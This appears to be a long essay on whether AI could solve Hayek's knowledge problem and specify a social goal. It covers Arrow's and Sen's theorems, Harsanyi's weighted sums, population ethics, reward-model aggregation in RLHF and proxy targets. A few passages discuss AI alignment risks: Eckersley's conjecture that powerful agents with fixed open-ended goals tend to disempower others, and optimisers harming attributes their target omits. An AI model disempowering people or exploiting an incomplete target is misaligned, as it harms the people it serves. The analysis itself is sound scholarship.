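Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic if a single mind had all the relevant information about resources and preferences. In the formula W(f(r, s)), an optimiser with this information would already have the correct s, f and W. Hayek objected that no single mind ever has all this information.

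Hayek conceded that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, one person may know that a machine is idle, while another knows which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. They can use this knowledge only if they make the decision themselves or actively help whoever does.

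Hayek thought planners underrated this knowledge because they underrated change. If a plan could run for years unchanged, officials might have time to gather what they needed, but in practice a supplier fails to deliver and somebody else has to step in the same day. National totals look steady because people keep making these small adjustments. Statistics also lump together things that differ in quality and location, so a table may show plenty of coal when most of it is in the wrong port.

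Hayek's alternative was to leave decisions to people on the spot and let prices supply the little they need to know about everyone else. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Thousands of firms then use less tin or switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, and hardly any of these firms need to know what happened. Hayek claimed only that they move in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly.

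Prices leave out some information too. If a tin smelter pours smoke over a village, the price of tin does not reflect the damage unless a court or a tax makes the smelter pay for it. Prices also respond more to a rich buyer's whim than to a poor buyer's need. Hayek's argument is therefore about using knowledge, and a society could use knowledge very well to pursue a bad goal.

In *The Digital Provide* (2007), the economist Robert Jensen studied a case close to Hayek's, the sardine trade in Kerala, India. Before mobile phones, a crew could land at a beach where buyers already had enough fish and throw its catch away, while buyers elsewhere on the coast went short. Once crews could phone ahead from their boats, price differences between beaches shrank sharply and the waste disappeared. Nobody had to gather information about catches and orders in one office. But a central dispatcher taking the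 same calls might have done as well, so the study is better evidence that local knowledge is valuable than that only markets can use it.

### Three claims about knowledge

People who cite Hayek often conflate three claims: that knowledge is dispersed, that some of it is tacit, and that some of it does not exist until people compete and choose.

A baker who knows that her oven stands idle on Tuesdays has dispersed knowledge in the simplest sense. She could type this fact into a form, so a planner's problem is to collect millions of such facts quickly and to give people a reason to report them honestly. Her feel for when dough is ready is tacit knowledge, an idea that the philosopher Michael Polanyi did most to develop. She can show it to an apprentice, but she could not write instructions that would do the same job. Finally, if nobody in her street has ever seen a loaf of black rye, neither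 she nor her neighbours know how many they would buy at four pounds each until she bakes some.

A machine would need different abilities in each case. Fast networks and cheap sensors help with the idle oven. For the dough, a model trained on recordings might reproduce the baker's results without anyone writing down her skill. For the rye loaf, the machine would have to predict a choice that nobody has faced, or somebody would have to try selling the loaf.

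The rye loaf example also involves time. *Bylund, “Austrian Economics and Knowledge”* (Kinsella, 2026) reprints the abstract of an article in which the economist Per Bylund separates knowledge problems from uncertainty. Uncertainty arises when people must act before anyone can know what buyers will value. Bylund argues that entrepreneurs earn profit by bearing this uncertainty, not by knowing more than others. If he is right, a planner could know everything that anyone knows today and still have to guess what buyers will value.

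### When local knowledge can travel

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, use a formal model to argue that AI weakens Hayek's case. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. First the parties settle who owns the cafés. Then each puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they produce something and share the proceeds.

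They divide the surplus using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns the café could earn something without headquarters, so ownership increases the manager's share. People tend to put in too little effort because they keep only part of what it produces, so an arrangement that gives them stronger reasons to invest raises the total surplus.

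Two numbers determine which arrangement does this better. The gain from coordination, λ, is what a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together, divided by what it yields when headquarters works with that manager's café alone. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the single-café yield that the manager could get without headquarters.

The model gives the same weight under both arrangements to the case in which all three parties cooperate, so that case drops out of the comparison. What remains of a manager's incentive is λ/6 under central ownership. Under local ownership it is 1/6 for working with headquarters plus α/2 for the option of working alone. Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive if

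λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough for central ownership to produce more surplus. The condition isn't necessary, because central ownership can also do so at a lower λ if headquarters is very productive. If a manager could achieve half as much alone, α is 0.5, and the condition is met when coordination makes extra effort more than 2.5 times as productive.

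All this assumes that knowledge can be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model Hayek's world by assuming that only a café's manager can hold its local knowledge and that the café is useless without it. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a second café when only the first manager is cooperating, so its incentives are the same whoever owns the cafés. Managers who give up ownership of their cafés, however, also lose the option of working alone. Local ownership therefore produces more surplus, however large the potential gain from coordination.

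They think AI makes more of this knowledge transferable. Software can read old paper records, learn skills from recordings of experienced workers, and find patterns in sales data that nobody had noticed. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge together with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Headquarters also has to process what it receives. With N local units, of which it can process K, the sufficient condition for central control becomes

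λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and an α of 0.5, the second factor is about 1.6. If headquarters can handle only five cafés, N/K is 2 and λ has to exceed about 3.2. If AI lets it handle all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.6. More processing power cannot lower it further, because the remaining threshold comes from the managers' ability to do well alone. With a thousand units and capacity for five, the threshold would be about 300, so a planner for a large economy would need to process a large share of it before this argument helped much.

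The version of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model with many units also favours centralisation in one respect, because it allows coordination gains only under central ownership or when everybody cooperates. Independent cafés that share a supplier and an ordering system get none of these gains in the model, although real ones might.

It is also a model of firms. A café chain buys coffee and ovens at market prices, so it doesn't face Mises's problem, and if headquarters misjudges a neighbourhood, customers can go to a competitor. The model also takes the measure of surplus as given, which is reasonable for a company that wants profit. But people in a whole society disagree about what counts as surplus, and a planner would have to settle that before using the formula.

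### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find their clearest examples in American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said that a store manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its software was generating replenishment orders for each store, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

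They also cite figures for the whole sector. Single-shop businesses accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and about a third in 2007. The share of the four largest retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

In the two company histories, decisions moved to headquarters. The national figures are weaker evidence of centralisation, because a large chain can leave its managers plenty of freedom, and chains can grow for other reasons, such as bargaining power with suppliers. The growth of chains fits the idea that information technology helps centralise decisions, but most of it came before today's AI, so it can't show how far AI will do the same. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not continue. They mention an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model run a small shop. The shop lost money, though they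 expect later versions to do better.

### Forces that push the other way

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons why control might stay local. Some knowledge may be hard to copy, especially when a decision depends on reading a face or on a rare case with little data. Even if machines made every decision, a distant one might react too slowly, which is why a rover on Mars has to steer itself. Contracts between machines would still leave out unforeseen events, so a local machine might need the right to act on its own. Privacy rules can also prevent a company from pooling data, and competition rules can block a merger. Finally, people may want a human judge or therapist.

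They expect the technical limits to shrink, partly because they assume AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. It is less clear why the limits set by law or by people's preferences should shrink too.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move from the centre to local managers. In many franchises, headquarters has the expertise in marketing and supply, while the local manager follows a manual. With a good AI system, an independent restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility but argue that central control will still do better where coordination matters a great deal and managers can achieve little alone.

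Goldfarb adds that AI may spread quickly to small firms, as the internet did, and that online marketplaces already give sellers shared payment and delivery systems while leaving business decisions to them. The second point concerns the assumption that coordination needs central ownership. He also has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. If the leap is legitimate, he writes, then by the same reasoning AI could also bring about a new era of entrepreneurial capitalism.

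### The argument over AI planning in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Martin Sandbu, a commentator at the Financial Times, argued that AI could make possible the planned economy that many people wanted in the twentieth century but that was unrealistic then. This main thesis appears in an extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), a post by a network that supports democratic economic planning.

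The most ambitious part of the argument is Sandbu's suggestion that AI could do better than prices by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost". Craig Pirrong, an economist who thinks the argument is nonsense, quotes it in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* (Streetwise Professor). Such predictions would answer the claim about dispersal. They would also answer the claim about tacit knowledge if a model can infer a skill from its results. They would answer the third claim only if the model could also predict what people will want from products nobody has offered them.

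The critics disagree about the problem of dispersed knowledge. Valentin Boboc, of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, mostly stresses the number of variables and the computing time, which belong to the later problem of calculating a plan. Pirrong says that AI can collect only a small part of what matters. A model might predict which car he would buy, but not how he weighs leisure against income, which may change from day to day. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu from the Dutch pension investor APG, accepts that AI might solve today's information problem, down to how many pairs of shoes people need and who can make them most cheaply.

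Pirrong's best point here is that employees know a good deal that they do not tell their employers, and companies spend heavily on accounts and bonus schemes to uncover it. A planner with better software would still have to ask people who may gain by withholding what they know. Pirrong is less convincing when he says that AI cannot keep up because it depends on its training data. A trained model can process this morning's sales figures without new training, and Walmart's headquarters was receiving live sales data decades ago.

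Two essays circulating by April 2026, before Sandbu's article, put more weight on tacit knowledge. The economist Peter Boettke, in *The Wisdom of the Market*, says that nobody can turn a shopkeeper's sense of customers' habits into a data point for an AI model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw the opposite conclusion from nearly the same example, because Walmart's systems can learn about customers from detailed till records. On shopping habits, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are more convincing, since a model with thousands of receipts does not need the shopkeeper's knowledge in a single data point.

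Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives a harder case, in which a bank manager senses from a borrower's posture and manner of speaking that something is wrong, though she could not list the signs. The essay concedes that Polanyi once treated driving as a skill that theory could not replace, and that cars now drive themselves. It replies that driving is mostly physical, whereas the manager interprets another person's intentions and has her own reputation at stake. But this reply predicts what machines will fail to learn, and driving shows that such predictions can be wrong. The essay's stronger argument is that no model can learn from a handshake that nobody chose to record, which applies equally to the unrecorded visits of the widow's neighbour.

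The critics agree most on the claim that some knowledge does not exist yet. Boboc argues that people discover preferences and prices by trading, so a planner who replaces the market also stops the process that produces the information the planner needs. APG's example is the iPhone, which consumers were not demanding in 2006. Cosmos Institute's is the Walkman, which Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 even though the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record.

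These examples prove less than they seem to. Something that does not exist yet can still be predictable, as tomorrow's weather often is. The critics must also show that demand for new things depends on ideas and experiences that today's data do not contain. This is plausible for the Walkman, but they would have to show it for each product, and an AI that invented a product might also predict its sales reasonably well. Morita was also an executive overruling his staff in a large hierarchy, and a state enterprise could have such an executive too. For every founder who ignored the surveys and succeeded, many others may have ignored them and failed.

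In the Walkman case, the market let Morita proceed without permission from a national board and let buyers refuse the product at Sony's expense. APG raises this point by asking who would choose which experiments an AI planner runs, which get more money and which stop. A planner could let thousands of teams make these choices separately and reward those whose products people bought. That might work, but it would be much closer to a market than to a single plan. The third claim is therefore a strong objection to one centre deciding everything, but a weaker one to public ownership or to using AI to choose among experiments.

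Pirrong also finds Sandbu's proposal circular. Sandbu wants AI to learn about preferences and technology from the prices of vast numbers of transactions. If AI then allocated the resources itself, those transactions would stop and no longer supply data. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint on large AI models and planning, makes this objection more precise. It argues that such models compress data from economies that markets have coordinated, and that without markets the data would contain no information about opportunity costs, meaning what people would have given for the same resources in their next best use. The preprint's own data, on the survival of 127 AI firms, do not test this claim because all the firms operated in markets.

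Lange's scheme avoids part of the objection because it keeps shops and lets people choose what to buy, so a planner could still learn what consumers want from what they pay. But there would be no bidding for furnaces, land and machine tools, which are the goods Mises's objection was about. A computer can calculate what a furnace is worth from a full list of production methods and aims, but drawing up that list would again require the managers' knowledge.

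American electricity markets show how far a central calculation can go when it draws on offers and bids from market participants. Pirrong notes that the organisations running many regional grids work rather like Lange and Lerner's board. Owners of power stations submit offers to supply electricity at particular places and hours, and buyers submit bids. A central program then works out which stations should run, and operators revise the schedule as conditions change. The program doesn't have to estimate what a broken turbine costs its owner, because the owner includes that cost in the offer. If the state owned every station, the same program could still run, but salaried managers would have to supply those numbers, which would again raise Hayek's question of why they should do so honestly.

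## Choosing the goal when people's values conflict

Suppose the planner has solved every problem with records and hidden knowledge, and knows which roofs leak, that the widow's neighbour knocks each morning, and how every household would respond to every possible rule. In the formula W(f(r, s)), both s and f are now correct. The planner can work out what each side would gain and lose if the town pulled down the widow's street to give young families another bedroom, but this doesn't settle whether the town should do it. Somebody has to decide how much the widow's loss of company counts against the families' extra space, and W has to contain that decision.

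Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, calls the idea of apolitical optimisation circular. Hardly anyone disputes the goal or the method when sensors predict which part of a machine will fail. With software that tracks pupils to improve their learning, people may share the goal but disagree about surveillance and the role of teachers. If a government wants AI to make "better" political decisions, people first have to agree on what "better" means, and reaching that agreement is the political work the system was supposed to replace.

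Rehak goes too far in saying that AI cannot help to solve such questions. A good forecast can settle a dispute between people who share a goal and disagree only about which policy will achieve it. But any disputes that remained once every fact was known would be about values.

### Three citizens and three plans

One way to specify W without imposing anybody's values is to ask the citizens what they prefer and combine their answers. Suppose a town can afford only one of three plans: rebuilding the old streets with larger flats, repairing the existing homes so that neighbours stay together, or cutting rents. Three citizens rank the plans as follows.

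| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rebuild | Repair | Cut rents |
| Boris | Repair | Cut rents | Rebuild |
| Chloe | Cut rents | Rebuild | Repair |

Ana and Chloe prefer rebuilding to repair, and Ana and Boris prefer repair to rent cuts. If majority preferences were consistent, a majority would therefore prefer rebuilding to rent cuts, but Boris and Chloe prefer rent cuts to rebuilding. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each citizen's own preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever sets the order of the votes, because if the town votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins.

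Majority voting is only one rule, and the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other would do better. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) he considered rules that turn citizens' rankings into a ranking for society, and set out conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. In their modern form there are five:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings the citizens turn out to have.
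- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every citizen prefers one plan to another, society ranks it higher too.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no citizen whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of two plans depends only on how the citizens rank those two.

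Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, no rule meets all five.

Independence is the least obvious condition. The Borda count, a points system, violates it. If each citizen's first choice gets two points, the second one point and the third none, all three plans score 3. If Boris then swaps his top two choices, ranking rent cuts first, repair second and rebuilding third, rent cuts rise to 4 points and rebuilding stays on 3. Society now prefers rent cuts to rebuilding, although no citizen has changed their mind about those two plans.

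Arrow's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every possible set of rankings, but many actual sets cause no trouble. If all three citizens had put repair first, there would have been nothing to argue about. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026), a preprint, goes further than this when it concludes from Arrow that there is no logically coherent way to define society's best interest that is also fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. The theorem also applies only to rules that start from rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow excluded information about how strongly people prefer things because he thought one person's strength of preference could not be compared with another's. The theorem also doesn't apply to Plato's approach, since a planner who ignores what citizens want is not combining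 their preferences.

Majority voting works if disagreement has enough structure. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles disappear when the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The middle voter's favourite then wins. Tax rates often fit this pattern. With three options on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. In the town's vote every plan is somebody's last choice, so the plans cannot be arranged in this way. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves readers to check this for the same set of rankings.

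Complete designs for society are unlikely to fall along a single scale, such as left to right. Citizens would have to judge housing, schooling, medicine and law together, and people who agree about taxes may disagree about schools. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when options differ on two or more dimensions, someone who chooses which options are put to a majority vote, and in what order, can usually lead voters from any option to any other. Splitting the design into separate questions helps, but a utopian engineer wants to decide everything at once because the parts interact.

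Allan Gibbard studied rules that require less than a full ranking. They keep Arrow's other conditions but require only strict preference to be transitive. If society strictly prefers A to B and B to C, it must strictly prefer A to C, but it may also prefer A to C while being indifferent between A and B and between B and C. He found that under any such rule, some group of citizens decides whenever its members agree, and each member can block a social preference that goes against their own. If the group includes everyone, the rule is fair but leaves most contested choices open.

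### When people care about each other's private lives

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen found a problem with weak Pareto, the seemingly harmless rule that people should get what they all want. His example in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) used a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that Britain had effectively banned until 1960.

In Sen's example, either a prude reads a book, a lewd man reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good, but would rather read it himself than see it wasted.

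Suppose each man may decide whether he reads the book when the other does not. The prude's choice ranks nobody reading it above the prude reading it. The lewd man's choice ranks the lewd man reading it above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks the prude reading it above the lewd man reading it, which completes a cycle. Sen's proof needs only two people with one private choice each.

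The trouble comes from preferences about other people's lives. A planner could ignore such preferences, but would first need to know which matters are private, and people disagree about that too. The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that rights should limit which outcomes society may rank, so the two men would decide about the book before any social ranking applied. This removes the cycle, but it also means that the planner cannot just maximise the satisfaction of preferences and expect that to protect liberty.

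### Adding up well-being

Arrow's and Sen's proofs use very little information about people. According to a post by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Arrow's framework excludes explicit value judgements comparing one person's utility with another's. Without that restriction, the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 case for a single scale is powerful.

Harsanyi measured strength of preference through gambles. Ana's favourite plan, rebuilding, is set at 1 and her least favourite, rent cuts, at 0. If she is indifferent between repair for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of rebuilding and a 10% chance of rent cuts, her utility for repair is 0.9. Boris gives rent cuts 0.3 on his own scale, and Chloe gives rebuilding 0.2 on hers.

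His theorem assumes that each citizen's choices among gambles follow the standard rules of expected utility, and that society's choices follow them as well. It also assumes that society is indifferent whenever every citizen is. Society's score must then take the form

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where each u is one citizen's utility and each a is a fixed weight, give or take a constant. A slightly stronger Pareto condition makes the weights positive. The form follows because a half-and-half gamble between two plans gives each citizen the average of their two utilities, and it has to give society the average of its two scores. A weighted sum respects averages in this way, whereas a rule such as squaring everyone's utility before adding does not.

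With equal weights, rebuilding scores 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2, repair scores 0.9 + 1 + 0 = 1.9, and rent cuts score 0 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. Repair ranks first, rent cuts second and rebuilding third, so there is no longer a cycle.

But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Setting each citizen's best plan at 1 and worst at 0 treats the gap between them as equally important for all three. Perhaps Ana wants a spare room while Chloe faces eviction. If Chloe's weight is 3, rent cuts score 3.3 and easily beat repair. Chloe would make the same choices among gambles whether her weight was 1 or 3, so her choices can't reveal it.

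Harsanyi thought people could make these comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes. People often do this, and they easily judge that a broken leg is worse for one child than a stubbed toe is for another. Sen pointed out that rough comparisons are sometimes enough. In the town, repair ranks first as long as Chloe's weight is below 1.6, so the planner only needs to be confident that her stakes are not much higher than the others'. If her weight might be anywhere from 1 to 3, the planner doesn't know which plan is best, even with perfect data about choices.

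The economist Peter Diamond attacked the assumption about society's gambles in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal needs. Harsanyi's sum gives the same score to handing the kidney to either patient and to tossing a coin, but many people think the coin is fairer. A defender can include fairness in the patients' own utilities, but then the planner must decide how much weight to give fair treatment. Sen and, later, John Weymark questioned whether a person's attitude to gambles measures well-being at all. A cautious person and a bold one could get equal pleasure from the same home, even if they would take different risks to get it.

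Harsanyi's argument is still the best reason to think that a planner could have one coherent target, a weighted sum of people's utilities. Anyone who rejects this sum has to reject one of the argument's assumptions, and each is attractive by itself. But the planner has to choose the weights, and that choice is an ethical judgement.

### Values without a common scale

Harsanyi assumed that each person can put everything they care about on one scale. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, thought no such scale could fit everything valuable, even within one life. He thought there are many genuine values, including liberty, equality, mercy and justice, and that some of them conflict by their nature. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected, and a spontaneous person cannot also plan everything carefully. This view, value pluralism, differs from relativism because Berlin thought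 people in other cultures could recognise these values as real even when they lived by different ones.

Berlin concluded in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) that a perfect society, in which all good things exist together, is "conceptually incoherent" and not merely out of reach. If he is right, even a much faster computer could not find one.

Berlin's conclusion depends both on values conflicting and on there being no common scale that identifies one mixture of them as best. If there were such a scale, a planner could call a society perfect if it had the best mixture of liberty and equality, even though the two conflict. Without one, many very different societies could each be "perfect" in the weak sense that no feasible alternative is better, because nobody can rank them. A planner who designed a blueprint for one of these societies would be making an ethical choice and could not present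 it as a calculation.

Some choices seem to involve incommensurable values but are hard only because facts are missing. A government choosing between a flood barrier and a hospital wing may struggle because nobody knows how many lives each would save, and more research would make that choice easier. Joseph Raz suggested a test for values that are truly incommensurable. Suppose someone thinks carefully about a town with more free choice and a town with closer neighbours, and judges neither better. The town with more free choice then gets a slightly better bus service. If the two towns had been exactly equal, the buses would now make that town the better one, so if the person still judges neither better, the towns were not equal to begin with.

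The test isn't decisive, because a few buses also wouldn't settle the question for somebody who simply doesn't know which town is better. Philosophers disagree about what the result means. John Broome treats many such cases as vagueness about which option is better, and Ruth Chang thinks the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On any of these views, a planner who gave each society a single number would be claiming more precision than anybody has.

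Partial rankings are therefore a reasonable reply to Berlin. They can rule out a town that is worse in every respect and leave citizens to choose among the rest. They also support Sen's later view that people can call one society more just than another without knowing what a perfect society would be. But they give the planner a shortlist rather than a single blueprint.

### People who do not exist yet

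This section has so far assumed that the same people will exist under every plan. But a plan for a whole society also affects who will exist, through its effects on housing, schools, medicine and the cost of raising children. Future people can't vote on the plan, and some of them will exist only if the planner chooses one policy over another.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems about ranking populations of different sizes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents one of the simplest. Suppose each person's well-being is measured by a number, where a life above zero is worth living and a life from 1 to 3 is barely worth living. Many people believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living. Let that happy population be a million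 people, each with a well-being of 100.

1. Raise the million to 101 and add a billion people at 1. Everyone who was there before gains, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the change makes nothing worse.
2. Now put everyone at 2. Anyone who cares about equality should agree that this is at least as good if there are enough badly off people to benefit, and a billion will do for the example.
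3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is plainly better.

If each step is right, a little over a billion people at 3 are better than the original million at 100. But the starting belief was that the million were at least as good, so we have to give up one of the four beliefs.

Ranking populations by total well-being leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than any happy one. Ranking by average well-being avoids this but has a worse result. Adding a million people at 90 to a million at 100 lowers the average to 95, while adding ten people in torment at −1,000 lowers it only to about 99.99, so adding the people in torment ranks as better. A theorem Arrhenius published in 2000 shows that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications, including one much like this result for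 averages.

Eckersley argues that these results apply to any machine with a strict objective function, meaning one that ranks every outcome. He also applies them to existing measures such as the quality-adjusted life-year, which Britain's National Health Service uses to compare treatments. Learning the objective from human feedback does not help if the result is still a complete ranking, since the people giving feedback hold the same incompatible beliefs. He thinks even small decisions can violate these principles. That seems less worrying for a program that books hospital scans, which rarely changes who will be born, than for a planner redesigning a whole society.

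One response is to accept an unwelcome conclusion. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists argued jointly in the journal *Utilitas* that a theory of population ethics can be acceptable even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Two years earlier, Eckersley had argued that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a machine while there was so little agreement. He is right about the politics, but the lack of agreement doesn't show that every answer is wrong.

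Another option is to weight each moral theory by credence, meaning how likely it is to be true. Suppose a planner has 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view. The two use different units, so the planner needs an exchange rate. The planner might count one point of average well-being as a million points of total well-being, which gives the happy million the same score on both theories. A population in which everyone is at 1 still scores higher overall once it has more than about 9.9 billion people. Adding people at the same level of well-being raises the total but not the average, so even a small credence in the total view determines the choice when populations are large enough. Eckersley makes the same objection to exchange rates generally, and adds that an imagined parliament of moral theories brings back a version of the problem.

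He prefers objectives that are openly uncertain. A machine could use a partial ranking, but he proves that the ranking must leave at least two links in such a cycle open, because the other links would settle a single open one. The machine could instead assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four beliefs above, so the four chances of a violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. With n conditions in the cycle, that 25% becomes 1/n.

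A machine facing such a conflict still has to act. It might wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Waiting is also a decision when a child needs treatment today. Asking people leaves the decision to citizens, who should probably make it, but then the machine has not specified the social order. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with open-ended goals and no uncertainty about them will almost always try to disempower others.

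Other writers would rule out some trade-offs altogether. The preprint *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes "constrained pluralism", which lets planners combine different values into one score only when agreed minimums, or floors, are met for matters such as health, autonomy and ecological conditions. No amount of extra entertainment could then make up for destroying a community's basic health. This fits many people's convictions better than a plain sum does. But if an absolute floor protects one person from falling slightly below a life worth living, no number of additional excellent lives could justify that fall. This strange consequence is one of the six implications in Arrhenius's longer theorem. Floors can also conflict, for example when a poor country can pay for clean water or vaccines but not both. Ruan would set the floors through public participation,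 so people must still reach political agreement before anyone can calculate a score.

### Whose preferences a language model learns

Developers of AI systems already combine conflicting judgements on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, annotators compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, usually by assuming that

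P(answer y beats answer z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this training treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion. If annotators hold different values, fitting the scores is in effect a vote among them.

With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the system ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, by how often each would beat a randomly drawn rival. It tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Many developers first replace each split verdict with the majority's choice, so the system instead ranks answers by how many rivals each beats by majority. This step can change which answer wins, even though an engineer may think of it as cleaning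 the data.

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose three citizens prefer rebuilding to repair and two prefer repair. Rebuilding wins by 3 points to 2. Then someone proposes a second repair plan, which everyone ranks just below the first. A first choice now earns two points and a second choice one, so the original repair plan beats rebuilding by 7 points to 6. A language model can produce dozens of near-copies of an answer by rewording it, so the result may depend on how the developer sampled the answers.

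Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has compared, so a single set of parameters has to fit all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank an answer below one that every annotator considers worse, because the fit favours patterns that matter more elsewhere in the data. This violates the weakest of Arrow's conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative rule from the same researchers, based on majority contests, that avoids this failure. The usual method can also give minority groups too little weight, a more political concern that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists among the method's known defects.

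Limits on how people disagree might help here too. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) likens models in which everyone judges answers by the same features to the limited sets of rankings that voting theorists study, such as Black's. If annotators differ only in how much they care about features like brevity and politeness, some combinations of rankings may never occur. But even with only two features, annotators' rankings of three answers can still form the same cycle as Ana, Boris and Chloe's.

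Richer information from each annotator helps more, because a single comparison from each may not distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly and bitterly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough to tell them apart, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. Developers could then aim at many different goals, but they would still have to choose one. Suppose one answer gives everyone a benefit of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. Adding the benefits ranks the two answers equally, but multiplying them favours the first, because 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1. More data about the annotators will not determine whether to add or multiply.

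A different method gives each answer a probability instead of relying on a single score. It chooses the probabilities so that, on average, no other mixture of answers would beat this one in a majority contest. For Ana, Boris and Chloe, each plan gets a probability of one third. Halpern and colleagues show that when annotators' choices closely follow their real preferences, this method's worst-case loss of well-being is about as low as such comparisons allow, while the usual method's can be at least twice as large.

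*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the aim of this research as finding a principled way to combine views that will continue to differ, rather than finding one true preference. This is sensible for a chatbot, which can vary its answers to the same question or learn what each user likes. But a town cannot demolish a street for one third of its residents and keep it for the rest, and drawing lots once would leave two of the three citizens under a plan they had not chosen. A society could come closer to giving different people different outcomes only if people could sort themselves into different communities, as Nozick proposed.

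## Writing the goal as a target for an optimiser

Suppose the citizens in the housing example come to agree that good housing means enough space, affordable rents and neighbours who can stay together, and agree on how much each of these counts. An official still has to write the target. The town has registers of floor space and rents, but nobody has measured whether neighbours can stay together, so the target covers only space and rent. This target is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

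Omissions like this are hard to avoid. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) points out that even someone buying a household product may care about its price, safety, looks, reliability, bulk and maker, and the list grows as they think about it. People are also unaware of many of the values they act on, as King Midas was when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Heylighen concludes that nobody can specify a mathematically complete utility function for decisions in the open world.

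Whether an incomplete target does harm depends on what the optimiser does to the things the target omits.

### What happens to the omitted attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine maximises a target that includes only some of those attributes.

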